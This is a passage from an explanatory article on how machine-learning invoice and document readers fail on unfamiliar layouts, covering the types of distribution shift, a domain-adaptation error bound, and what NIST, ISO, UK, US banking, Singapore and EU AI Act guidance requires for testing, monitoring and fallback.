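# AI performance on inputs unlike the training data: what risk management guidance asks, and whether it works

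## What it means for an input to differ from the training data

Machine learning systems learn a task from examples, and they tend to make more errors on inputs that differ from those examples. For example, a firm might train a model to read invoices from its forty suppliers. Staff mark the correct invoice number, date and total on several thousand past invoices, and the model learns from these to find the same fields on new ones. It works well enough that the firm stops typing invoices in by hand. The firm then takes on another supplier, whose invoices hold the same information, but the total is at the top right, the invoice number has a different label and the table of goods has an extra column. The model has not changed, but it gets some of these invoices wrong because its examples included none like them.

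Firms often meet this problem because each supplier designs its own invoice. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) lists vendors, languages, fonts and formatting practices among the sources of variety. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) uses artificial Spanish electricity bills modelled on those of real retailers. Across these bills, the same content can appear in tables, boxes or columns, and a billing date can appear as "12 de enero de 2021", "12/01/2021" or "12.01.2021". A template is the fixed layout that documents from one source share.

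### From page to fields

A typical reader turns a page into fields in four steps, and an unfamiliar format can break any of them.

Processing starts with an image or file from a scanner, phone or PDF converter. Content can disappear even at this stage. The conversion tool that Gómez and Sánchez used could not extract text from page margins, embedded images or graphical elements. If a supplier prints its tax number inside its logo, such a tool would leave the number out.

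Text recognition, also known as optical character recognition (OCR), then turns the picture into characters. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP and Stanford University, collects errors that models from 2024 and 2025 made on business documents. One model read the part number "KL-840I", which ends in a capital I, as "KL-8401". Another error replaced a Latin X with the Greek letter chi, which looks the same on screen but will not match the part number in a database. Shen and colleagues attribute the first error to the similarity of the two characters, combined with typeface, resolution or noise. A new supplier's documents can differ in all three of these conditions at once. Accuracy also depends on the choice of OCR software. In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026), the same extraction model got 87.27%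 of 762 fields right with one OCR engine and 75.20% with another.

In the layout step, the system works out how the page is organised, including where the table is, which cells form a row, and in what order to read the blocks. *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system has to locate and classify a region before it can extract the contents. If it fails to locate the region, the output has missing passages or broken structure, or repeats the same text over and over. Smaller errors also do harm. In one of the SAP examples, the model returned 12, from the neighbouring row, instead of the correct quantity, 3.

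In the last step, field assignment, the system uses the text and its arrangement to decide which piece of text is the invoice number. *EvoKIE* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows two invoices with similar layouts, one of which labels the number "Invoice No." and the other "No of invoice". A rule that looks for the exact text of the first label finds nothing on the second invoice. The paper also shows two invoices with different mastheads and tables that a single rule reads correctly, because both have the same label with the value in the same position next to it. How familiar a page looks to a person therefore doesn't reliably show how easy it is for the software, which depends on the features of the page the model relies on.

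According to Shen and colleagues, most mature systems in industry still run OCR first and then a second model that sorts the text into fields, and OCR errors carry forward into the second model. The INF Team's *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in systems with more stages, where later stages have difficulty recovering a region that the layout stage has misplaced. As a rough calculation, if each of four steps is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 96% of the time. If an unfamiliar format lowers each step to 95%, the chain falls to about 81%.

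Newer systems replace the chain with a single model that converts the page image directly into structured output. This removes the hand-overs between stages, but the model still depends on its training examples. The INF Team reports that models trained only to imitate labelled pages often perform noticeably worse on unfamiliar templates. Large general-purpose models are trained on a far wider range of examples, and Gómez and Sánchez found that they performed well across electricity bill templates where an older classifier had not. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes very large models as "fundamentally bounded by their training data". A firm that uses such a model usually cannot inspect that data, so it cannot be sure which of its invoices are unfamiliar.

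### The training distribution and the kinds of shift

The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs from which a model learned. Frequency matters as much as range. If one supplier sent a third of the invoices in the training set and another sent only two invoices, the model can learn plenty about the first supplier's invoices and almost nothing about the second's. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind that is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it, so the second supplier's invoices may count as OOD even though the training set includes two of them. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

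Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, formally define data as OOD when the joint probability of inputs and right answers differs from that in training. This definition works for whole datasets but helps less with a single invoice, which has no distribution of its own, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a "kind". Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining OOD data by its difference from the training data and separate four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. The same objection applies to a vendor's promise that its reader handles unseen documents, which could mean rotated scans of known invoices or the first invoice from a new country.

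Tamang and colleagues sort the causes of shifts into four groups. The people who assemble a dataset may select it badly, for instance by discarding the kind of illegible handwriting that people still produce. Conditions may change after training. The way data is measured may change, as when an office buys scanners with a different resolution. New categories may also appear, such as the first customs declaration in a stream of invoices.

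To separate the kinds of shift, we can write x for an input (here, a page) and y for the right answer. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of page arrives, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer for page x.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The forty-first supplier is an example. Its pages look different, but a clerk would find the amount due by the same rules as before.

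Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in the mix of cases. The frequency of each correct answer, p(y), changes, while cases with a given answer look the same as before. For example, software might sort incoming post into invoices and credit notes. After a product recall, credit notes rise from 2% of the post to 20%. Suppose the appearance of a smudged page is five times as likely for a credit note as for an invoice. Before the recall, such a page had about a 9% chance of being a credit note, so "invoice" was the better label. Now the chance is about 56%. A model that still uses the old mix will keep labelling such pages as invoices and will be wrong on more than half of them.

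*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that the boundary between these two shifts is thin. The change in the mix altered p(y|x) only because the smudged page was ambiguous. If every page were unambiguous, p(y|x) would stay the same and the recall would also count as covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, makes the same point about labels that the input fully determines.

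In concept drift, p(y|x) itself changes over time, so the right answer for the same input changes. Suppose a model assigns each invoice to an expense account, and in January the finance department moves software subscriptions from "office costs" to "IT services". Subscription invoices look the same as they did in December, but "office costs" is now the wrong answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest of the shifts to adapt to, since p(y|x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. The right answer can also differ between places. For example, 03/04/2026 means 3 April on a Spanish invoice and 4 March on an American one.

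Real cases mix these kinds of shift. A supplier from abroad brings a new layout and may also bring a new date convention. Covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) is the same in training and in use, but a layout that never occurred in training has no earlier p(y|x) to compare. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that existing measures of change in p(y|x) are ill-defined in this case. It proposes pairing new inputs with training inputs so that the total matching cost is lowest, then comparing the answers within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the same approach to define a quantity that can be estimated. For the firm, the claim that only the layout has changed is an assumption about the new supplier, and somebody has to check it by reading the invoices.

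### Why low training error carries no guarantee elsewhere

Training usually means adjusting a model until its average error over the training examples is as small as possible, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Tamang and colleagues explain that this method is justified if the examples are a large random sample from the distribution the model will face in use. The average error on the examples is then close to the average error in use, so making the first small also makes the second small.

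When the distributions differ, that argument no longer holds, because the average doesn't cover inputs like the new ones. Two models can have the same training error and behave differently on the forty-first supplier's invoices. Suppose one finds the total by looking for the words "Total due" and the other takes the bottom number in the right-hand column. Both are always right on the forty existing suppliers, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) makes the careful claim that performance may degrade, because training minimised the error for a different domain. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that minimising the pooled error leads a model to exploit every correlation in the training data, whether dependable or accidental, and concludes that performance inevitably collapses once the accidental ones vanish.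 That conclusion is too strong, since a model that happens to rely on the label will read the new invoice correctly, although the firm no longer has a reason to expect this.

Some guarantee is possible if one is willing to measure more. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a number on a page is the total. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it runs:

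error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½ × distance between the two distributions + λ

The distance counts only differences between old and new pages that could affect the output of models of the given type. It is large when two such models agree on the old pages but disagree on the new ones. If the two total-finders above never disagree on existing suppliers but disagree on 60% of decisions for the new one, half the distance is at least 0.60.

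The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single model can achieve, added across the two distributions. It is small only if one model can do well on both. If American and Spanish invoices carried the date 03/04/2026 and nothing on the page showed the country, no single model could be right on both, and λ would be large however much the firm trained on its old invoices. Ben-David and colleagues require only that some model does well on both distributions, whereas work on covariate shift assumes that the rule for right answers is the same in both.

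If the training error is 2%, half the distance is 0.10 and λ is 3%, the error in use cannot exceed 15%. If half the distance is 0.60 instead, the limit rises to 65%, which gives little assurance.

A firm can estimate the distance without knowing any right answers by training a second classifier to tell old pages from new ones. The better this classifier does, the further apart the distributions are. El Hachem and colleagues ran such a test on pages with unfamiliar structures, and a simple classifier distinguished them from the training pages almost perfectly. λ is harder to estimate because it depends on the right answers for the new pages, which the firm does not yet have. For this reason, even a distance of zero might not suffice, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

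The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large distance allows a high error but doesn't guarantee one. El Hachem and colleagues greatly improved their model's output on those same distant pages by giving it a map of each page's layout.

### A small share of documents, half of the errors

An overall accuracy figure can conceal all of this. Suppose that 95% of a firm's documents are familiar and its software reads 98% of them correctly, while the other 5% are unfamiliar and it reads 60% of those correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or 96.1%. Now let the unfamiliar share rise to 25%, perhaps because the firm has bought a competitor with suppliers of its own. For every 1,000 documents the counts are:

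| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, 5% unfamiliar | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Read wrongly | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Documents, 25% unfamiliar | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Read wrongly | 15 | 100 | 115 |

At the start, the 50 unfamiliar documents produce about half of all the errors, even though overall accuracy is 96.1%, close to the 98% that the firm expected. After the purchase, accuracy falls to 88.5% and the number of errors nearly triples. This is entirely due to the change in p(x), because the software is as accurate on each kind of document as it was before.

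The INF Team scores document types separately because a single overall score "can hide systematic failures on narrow slices". *Invoice Information Extraction* recommends separate figures for unseen supplier templates, which a firm can produce only if it has kept a record of the templates in its training set. Scores also depend on whether fields or whole documents are counted. Liu and colleagues count a document as correct only when every field is correct. By that standard, a system that gets each field right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get 87% of 14-field invoices right.

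### Deliberate attacks and ordinary errors

A field can be wrong because of a deliberate attack, in which someone shapes the input to make the system fail, rather than because the input is unfamiliar. A fraudster might add faint text that a clerk overlooks and the software reads as the supplier's bank account number. Defences against attack start from a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can alter and by how much. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural distribution shift does not imply. For example, a guarantee against small changes to a few pixels does not extend to a new supplier whose whole page is different. The two problems overlap in their statistics, and Tamang and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, as evidence that even subtle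 changes in the data can matter. In practice, an attacker who meets a defence looks for a way round it, unlike a supplier who sends an odd invoice.

Ordinary errors happen on familiar inputs, like the 19 mistakes in 950 documents above. A firm can estimate their rate in advance by holding back some of its existing suppliers' invoices and testing the software on them. This test gives no estimate for the forty-first supplier. The firm also can't tell from a single mistake what caused it. The software may read a capital I as the digit 1 because of a poor scan from an old supplier or because of a new supplier's standard typeface. If the typeface is the cause, the error is likely to recur on that supplier's later invoices, and the firm will be able to find it by comparing error rates between suppliers.

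## What risk management guidance asks for

Guidance on AI risk acknowledges that a system will sometimes receive inputs unlike those its developers trained and tested it on. The main texts ask an organisation to find out where the system works, write down its limits, monitor its results in use, and have a way to carry on when it fails. They differ in who has to do this and what happens if nobody does. Most set no minimum accuracy and give no method for deciding whether an input is unfamiliar.

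### The texts and their legal force

The best-known voluntary guidance is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which any organisation can use. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each divided into numbered subcategories, such as MEASURE 2.5, that describe results the organisation should achieve. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those topics have little to do with unfamiliar inputs, so the instruction itself gives no reason to expect changes to the subcategories discussed below, though the revision may go further. The 2023 wording stands until NIST publishes a new version.

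Two international standards are also voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and audits through which an organisation controls its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI, not how accurate its products are, so an invoice reader from a certified vendor may still misread a new supplier's invoices. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance, without certification, on applying the general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. It lists the complexity of a system's environment as a source of risk because designers cannot foresee every situation in a complex environment.

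The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) in September, mainly for public sector teams that design, buy or run AI systems. It follows the Orange Book, the government's general guide to risk management, and contains a long list of questions, a scoring method and suggested treatments for common risks. The government describes the toolkit as "a starting point", and teams choose the treatments that suit their case.

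American banks have had guidance on models since 2011, in a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. According to a footnote, however, they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

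The guidance also defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

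Because of these exclusions, whether the guidance covers a document-processing system depends on how the system works, even though an unfamiliar layout can cause errors in all of the systems described here. If a bank reads invoices with a fixed set of rules for each template, the guidance does not apply. If the bank replaces those rules with text recognition and a trained classifier, the guidance may apply, depending on whether an invoice number counts as a quantitative estimate. If the bank then moves to a generative model that writes out the fields directly from the page image, the guidance does not apply. For tools outside the guidance, the agencies leave the choice of controls to the bank's risk management and governance practices.

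More guidance may follow. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information collects comments and doesn't create any duties.

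The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines with a wider scope on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, specifies that this includes generative AI and AI agents. They therefore cover a bank's use of a generative model to read invoices, which the American guidelines do not. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations: institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them across a system's life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk.

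Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Digital Policy Alert describes the 2027 requirements as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 requirements as covering life cycle controls and capability. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), a law firm's summary of the consultation draft, describes the same division. In that draft, MAS placed testing, human oversight and monitoring among the life cycle controls. If the final text keeps that arrangement, institutions have until October 2028 to meet the expectations most relevant to unfamiliar inputs. MAS will also consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI.

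MAS can consider how well an institution follows its guidelines when it assesses that institution's risk, so a supervised bank has a stronger reason to follow them than to follow a voluntary framework. Breaching the guidelines does not, however, carry the legal penalties that breaching a formal MAS notice does.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law, and a company that breaches the duties described below can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as machinery, or is such a product itself.

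An ordinary invoice reader is not on the list. Even in a listed area, the Act exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, and its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The provider of software that copies the salary from a payslip into a bank's loan application could argue that it is exempt, but would have to document its reasons. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. So the strictest of these texts does not apply to most document readers, although an error in the salary field could still lead to the wrong loan decision.

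Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company should therefore take its date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not from a summary written in 2024 or 2025.

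### Finding and recording the limits

NIST takes its definitions of validity, reliability and robustness from international standards. Validity is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Because validity and reliability refer to a stated use and stated conditions, software that reads invoices can be valid and reliable for forty existing suppliers without being robust to invoices from a new one.

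The framework's description of robustness also covers unanticipated uses and includes limiting potential harm to people when the system operates in an unexpected setting. By that standard, a document reader that leaves the total blank on an unfamiliar page is better than one that guesses, even though neither has read the page correctly.

Two subcategories turn these ideas into documentation tasks. Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents the limits on how far its results generalise beyond the conditions of development. Under MAP 2.2, it documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee the output, in enough detail to help those people make decisions. The framework does not define "knowledge limits". An earlier NIST publication on explainable AI (2021) used the term for the principle that a system should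 operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

For the invoice reader, a useful record might list the suppliers, languages and file types in the tests, give the accuracy for each, and state that nobody tested handwritten invoices. A clerk who receives a handwritten invoice would then know to type it in. If the vendor wrote only that accuracy "may vary on unusual documents", the record would not help the clerk decide what to do, and MAP 2.2 is meant to help with such decisions.

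Federal Reserve guidance names two tests that can help find a model's limits. Out-of-sample testing uses data that the developers kept out of training. Out-of-time testing uses data from a different period, usually a later one. Both test a model on examples it has not seen, but those examples may not include unfamiliar kinds of input.

An out-of-sample test on a randomly held-back set of invoices from the firm's forty suppliers contains no new layouts. An out-of-time test may contain a few. Suppose the firm tests the reader on 2,500 invoices from the following three months, of which 50 come from two new suppliers. At the accuracies used earlier, 98% on familiar invoices and 60% on new ones, the overall score is about 97.2%, which looks like a pass. To measure performance on new suppliers, the firm would have to leave every invoice from some suppliers out of training and report the score on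 those suppliers separately. The guidance allows for such a test but does not mention it, saying only that testing "may include a range of activities" and that the rigour should match the model's complexity and importance.

When a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, the agencies also regard it as sound practice to consider further analysis of the new use and its limits, and to review the existing controls. Running the invoice reader on customs declarations would clearly count as a new use. It is less clear whether reading a new supplier's invoices would, because the purpose is the same and only the input has changed. A bank could therefore follow this advice carefully and never review the reader when a supplier joins.

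The EU's AI Act goes further on testing. Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk AI system, covering both its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must test the AI system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy and robustness established in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

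Of these provisions, Article 13 comes closest to requiring providers to warn about unfamiliar inputs. A provider that knows its system is less accurate on low-resolution scans has to say so. The duty also covers circumstances that the provider could foresee, so a provider that sells a document reader across Europe could hardly claim that Portuguese documents were unforeseeable. It is less clear how the duty applies to a layout that nobody has thought of.

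The UK's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes two questions on technical robustness that a team should ask. The first is whether the system performs as intended when it meets "unexpected situations and data". The second is whether the developers trained the model under simulated adverse conditions and natural drift, meaning gradual change in the data. A team that bought its document reader from a vendor may be unable to answer the second question. It can answer the first in a day by testing the reader on a set of unusual documents, but the toolkit does not specify how unusual they should be or how many the team needs.

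### Watching for decline in use

Tests before launch cover only the inputs that somebody has thought to collect, so all the main texts also include some form of monitoring. In MEASURE 2.4, NIST asks organisations to monitor the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components in production. Monitoring components is useful for a document-reading system, because text recognition may get worse while the later steps work as before. The subcategory does not specify what to measure or how often. NIST has since described the difficulties of monitoring in a separate report, AI 800-4.

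The Federal Reserve guidance is more specific about causes. Monitoring should evaluate whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of the data or market conditions. A bank knows about several of these changes before any error appears. If it buys a competitor, for example, its staff can plan extra checks for the week when the mix of documents is expected to change.

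The guidance pairs monitoring with outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. For a credit model, the bank may wait years to learn whether the borrower repaid. A clerk can check an invoice reader's output against the page in a minute, but checking every page is expensive, and the bank bought the reader to avoid that work. When outcomes analysis shows persistent deviations beyond the bank's own thresholds, the agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model.

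The guidance also recommends assessing models together, because aggregate risk includes the chance that several fail at once when they depend on the same assumptions, data or methods. For example, a bank might use one text recognition engine for invoices, payslips and loan applications. A new typeface or scanner could then affect all three at once, and a team that monitored only the invoice reader would underestimate the damage.

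The UK toolkit recommends alerts for when performance in production differs from pre-launch test results, or when the system detects anomalies. It suggests that, depending on the context, staff could flag possible incidents in real time and review outputs. Comparing performance with earlier tests requires a record of those tests and correct answers for at least some of the live documents. Anomaly alerts don't require correct answers, but they do require a way to recognise anomalies.

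Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system shares the monitoring with its deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in a way proportionate to the risks. Deployers hold much of that data, so Article 26 requires them to monitor the system's operation according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If one deployer finds that a document-reading system fails on a certain form, the provider can in principle warn the others.

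### Falling back when the system fails

NIST deals with failure most directly in MEASURE 2.6. The organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly if it has to operate beyond its knowledge limits. In an aircraft or a factory, failing safely may mean a controlled stop. For the invoice reader, it could mean sending the page to a clerk without paying anything. The subcategory concerns safety risks, so a firm might decide that it doesn't cover a mistaken payment, but the same design would still be useful.

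Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation should have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It should also assign responsibility for using them, which is easy to neglect. If an invoice reader starts to confuse net and gross totals, somebody in accounts payable needs the authority to switch it off and a way to pay invoices without it.

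The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists seven treatments for poor accuracy or performance:

- a policy on how far people must be involved in decisions
- regular testing and monitoring against defined acceptable limits
- incident response procedures, with alerts
- procedures to bypass or deactivate the system, with a backup
- tests under stress by outside experts
- warnings to users about the system's limitations
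- training and proficiency standards for users

Bypass procedures and incident response are the most useful treatments when a new layout first arrives. The others either reduce the chance of a problem or help people notice it. The toolkit also advises teams to review the thresholds that would trigger a bypass, which implies they have set some.

In one line, the toolkit suggests warning users that they rely on outputs at their own risk and are responsible for verifying them. It classifies this as transferring the risk, but the users who take on that risk usually know the least about the model's training data. Elsewhere the toolkit asks whether the user has "the requisite expertise and information" for the role, and a team should answer that question before relying on the warning.

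Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Those people should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 lists technical backup or fail-safe plans as measures that may help make these systems robust.

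The American bank guidance covers stopping a model in less detail. Its clearest provision concerns models that a bank uses before validation is complete, perhaps because of an urgent business need. In that case the agencies suggest telling stakeholders about the limitations, restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The bank would have to make the connection itself, but the same controls would suit a model that reads invoices when it processes the first few hundred from a new supplier, because nobody has yet checked its results on those invoices either.

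### Who must act: provider and deployer

The AI Act calls the party that builds or supplies an AI system the provider, and the party that uses it the deployer. The distinction is useful under the other texts too, because each party knows something the other doesn't. For example, the provider of an invoice reader knows, or can find out, which documents its model was trained on, while the firm using the reader knows that a supplier from Vietnam starts next month. Both facts are needed to judge whether the reader is likely to have trouble with the new invoices, so either the provider needs to describe its training and test documents or the firm needs to send the provider some of those invoices.

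The AI Act divides the duties between provider and deployer. The provider of a high-risk system tests it, states its limits, designs it for human oversight and runs the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Under Article 26, the deployer follows the instructions and assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To the extent that it controls the input data, the deployer must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A firm that uses a system to read invoices cannot control how suppliers design them, but it can control which pages the system receives, so this duty could reasonably lead it to withhold some pages. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

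Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A company that bought a general document reader and adapted it to rank job applications could become responsible for the tests, the instructions and the monitoring.

Financial regulators focus on the institution they supervise. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), an institution in Singapore will be accountable for AI used in the services it delivers, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A bank there cannot answer a complaint about a misread document by blaming its vendor, though it can negotiate for information or compensation in its contract with the vendor.

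The Federal Reserve guidance takes the same general approach, but acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over the code, data or methodology that a bank would have for a model built in-house. The agencies still consider it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, to have somebody inside or outside the bank validate it, and to monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose. If the vendor of a document reader refuses to describe its training documents, the bank can still run the reader on the bank's own documents and count the errors. This measures performance on the layouts the bank already has, but gives little warning of how the reader will perform on a new layout.

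To close part of this gap, the UK toolkit suggests that a public body test third-party elements itself, arrange for suppliers to report known or potential issues, keep a backup for functions that depend on a supplier, and seek warranties and indemnities in the contract. An indemnity may recover money lost to a wrong payment, but staff could learn beforehand that the reader has trouble with a certain kind of document only from a supplier's report.

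NIST addresses "AI actors", a broad term for the people and organisations involved in a system's life cycle, and leaves them to assign responsibilities rather than dividing duties between two legal roles. It notes that the organisation developing a system may measure risk differently from the one deploying it. For example, a vendor might report the share of invoice fields that are correct, while the customer cares about the share of invoices with no errors. A firm that adopts the framework with its vendor therefore has to agree with the vendor on which measure to use and who will take it.

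### What the texts leave open

The first gap is that the guidance leaves the organisation or the provider to choose the numerical limits. The AI Act requires thresholds to be set in advance, the UK toolkit asks for "defined acceptable limits", and the American bank guidance refers to thresholds that the bank has established. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance.

Leaving the choice of threshold open makes sense because no regulator could list every use, and an accuracy of 95% might be fine for software that files old invoices but unacceptable for software that pays new ones. But it also lets a vendor choose a threshold that its system already meets, or set a single threshold for all documents, which could hide poor results on new templates. A duty to set thresholds would better address unfamiliar inputs if it required a separate threshold for them.

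The same vagueness affects alerts. Suppose a reader scored 98% before launch, and a check of 200 recent invoices finds 8 errors, an accuracy of 96%. Read literally, the UK advice calls for an alert, because the live result differs from the test result. Yet a reader whose accuracy had not changed would make 8 or more errors in such a sample about one time in twenty. The team has to decide how large a difference deserves attention and how many invoices to check, because the advice gives neither number.

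The numbers in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* measure a risk's likelihood and impact. A team scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood above 80% scores 5, and one below 5% scores 1. A financial loss between £10,000 and £50,000 counts as minor and scores 2, while one above £1 million counts as catastrophic and scores 5.

Suppose a public body expects its invoice reader to misread 40 invoices from new suppliers in a year, at a cost of £500 each. The £20,000 loss is almost certain, so the risk scores 5 × 2 = 10. The body also sees a 4% chance that the reader will miss a decimal point on an unfamiliar layout and turn £12,500.00 into £1,250,000, which would cost it £1,237,500. That risk scores only 1 × 5 = 5, but its expected cost is £49,500, more than twice that of the routine errors. The toolkit allows teams to weight scores by importance, and they should do so here.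 It also acknowledges that historical data on AI risks is scarce, so a figure such as 4% would probably be a judgement.

The guidance also gives no method for deciding whether an input is unfamiliar, which is a harder gap to fill. It refers to knowledge limits, anomalies and unexpected data as if staff or software will recognise them. A system can fail safely beyond its knowledge limits only if someone or something detects that it has passed them. Documenting the limits helps when staff can see that an input falls outside them, as with a handwritten page or a document in another language. It helps much less with layouts, because a clerk cannot tell by eye which ones the software will handle poorly.

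A firm can fill this gap with a simple rule, such as treating the first 50 invoices from any new supplier as unfamiliar and having a clerk check them. This needs no special software and would fit the advice on monitoring and human involvement. It would fail when an existing supplier changes its layout without notice, and it would waste time on new suppliers whose invoices the invoice reader handles well. Scoring each page for unfamiliarity could avoid both problems if the scores were dependable. The texts don't require such scoring or set a standard for it.

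The table compares the duties, the parties responsible for them and their force.

| Text | Main duty for inputs outside tested conditions | Responsible party | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Record limits, monitor, fail safely, be able to deactivate | Organisations that build or use the system | Voluntary; revision in progress |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 (2023) | Run a process to assess and treat AI risks | The organisation that adopts them | Voluntary; certification for 42001 only |
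| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) | Ask about unexpected data, set limits, plan a bypass | Public sector project team | Advisory |
| SR 26-2, Federal Reserve and other agencies (2026) | Test, review new uses, monitor, validate vendor models | The bank | Non-binding; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| MAS guidelines (2026) | Manage risks across the life cycle | The financial institution, including for third-party AI | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 and October 2028 |
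| EU AI Act (2024) | Test against set thresholds, state limits, allow oversight, monitor | Provider, with separate duties for the deployer | Law with fines, for high-risk systems; start date depends on the amended timetable |

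## Five views on what to rely on

Most of the guidance combines several safeguards, but people disagree about which to rely on most. Suppose the firm can afford one improvement to its invoice reader. It could test the reader on every new supplier's invoices before using it on them, buy software that flags unfamiliar pages, pay clerks to check more of the output, measure accuracy every week, or switch to a model with broader training. Each option makes sense only under certain assumptions, and people who favour one option often doubt the assumptions behind another.

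### Tested limits

Safety engineers would use a system only in conditions it was designed and tested for. They call those conditions the operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving. DGITM (2022), a document from the French government's transport directorate, traces the definition to the US Department of Transportation in 2016. The definition covers the road types, speeds, weather and times of day in which an automated function should work properly.

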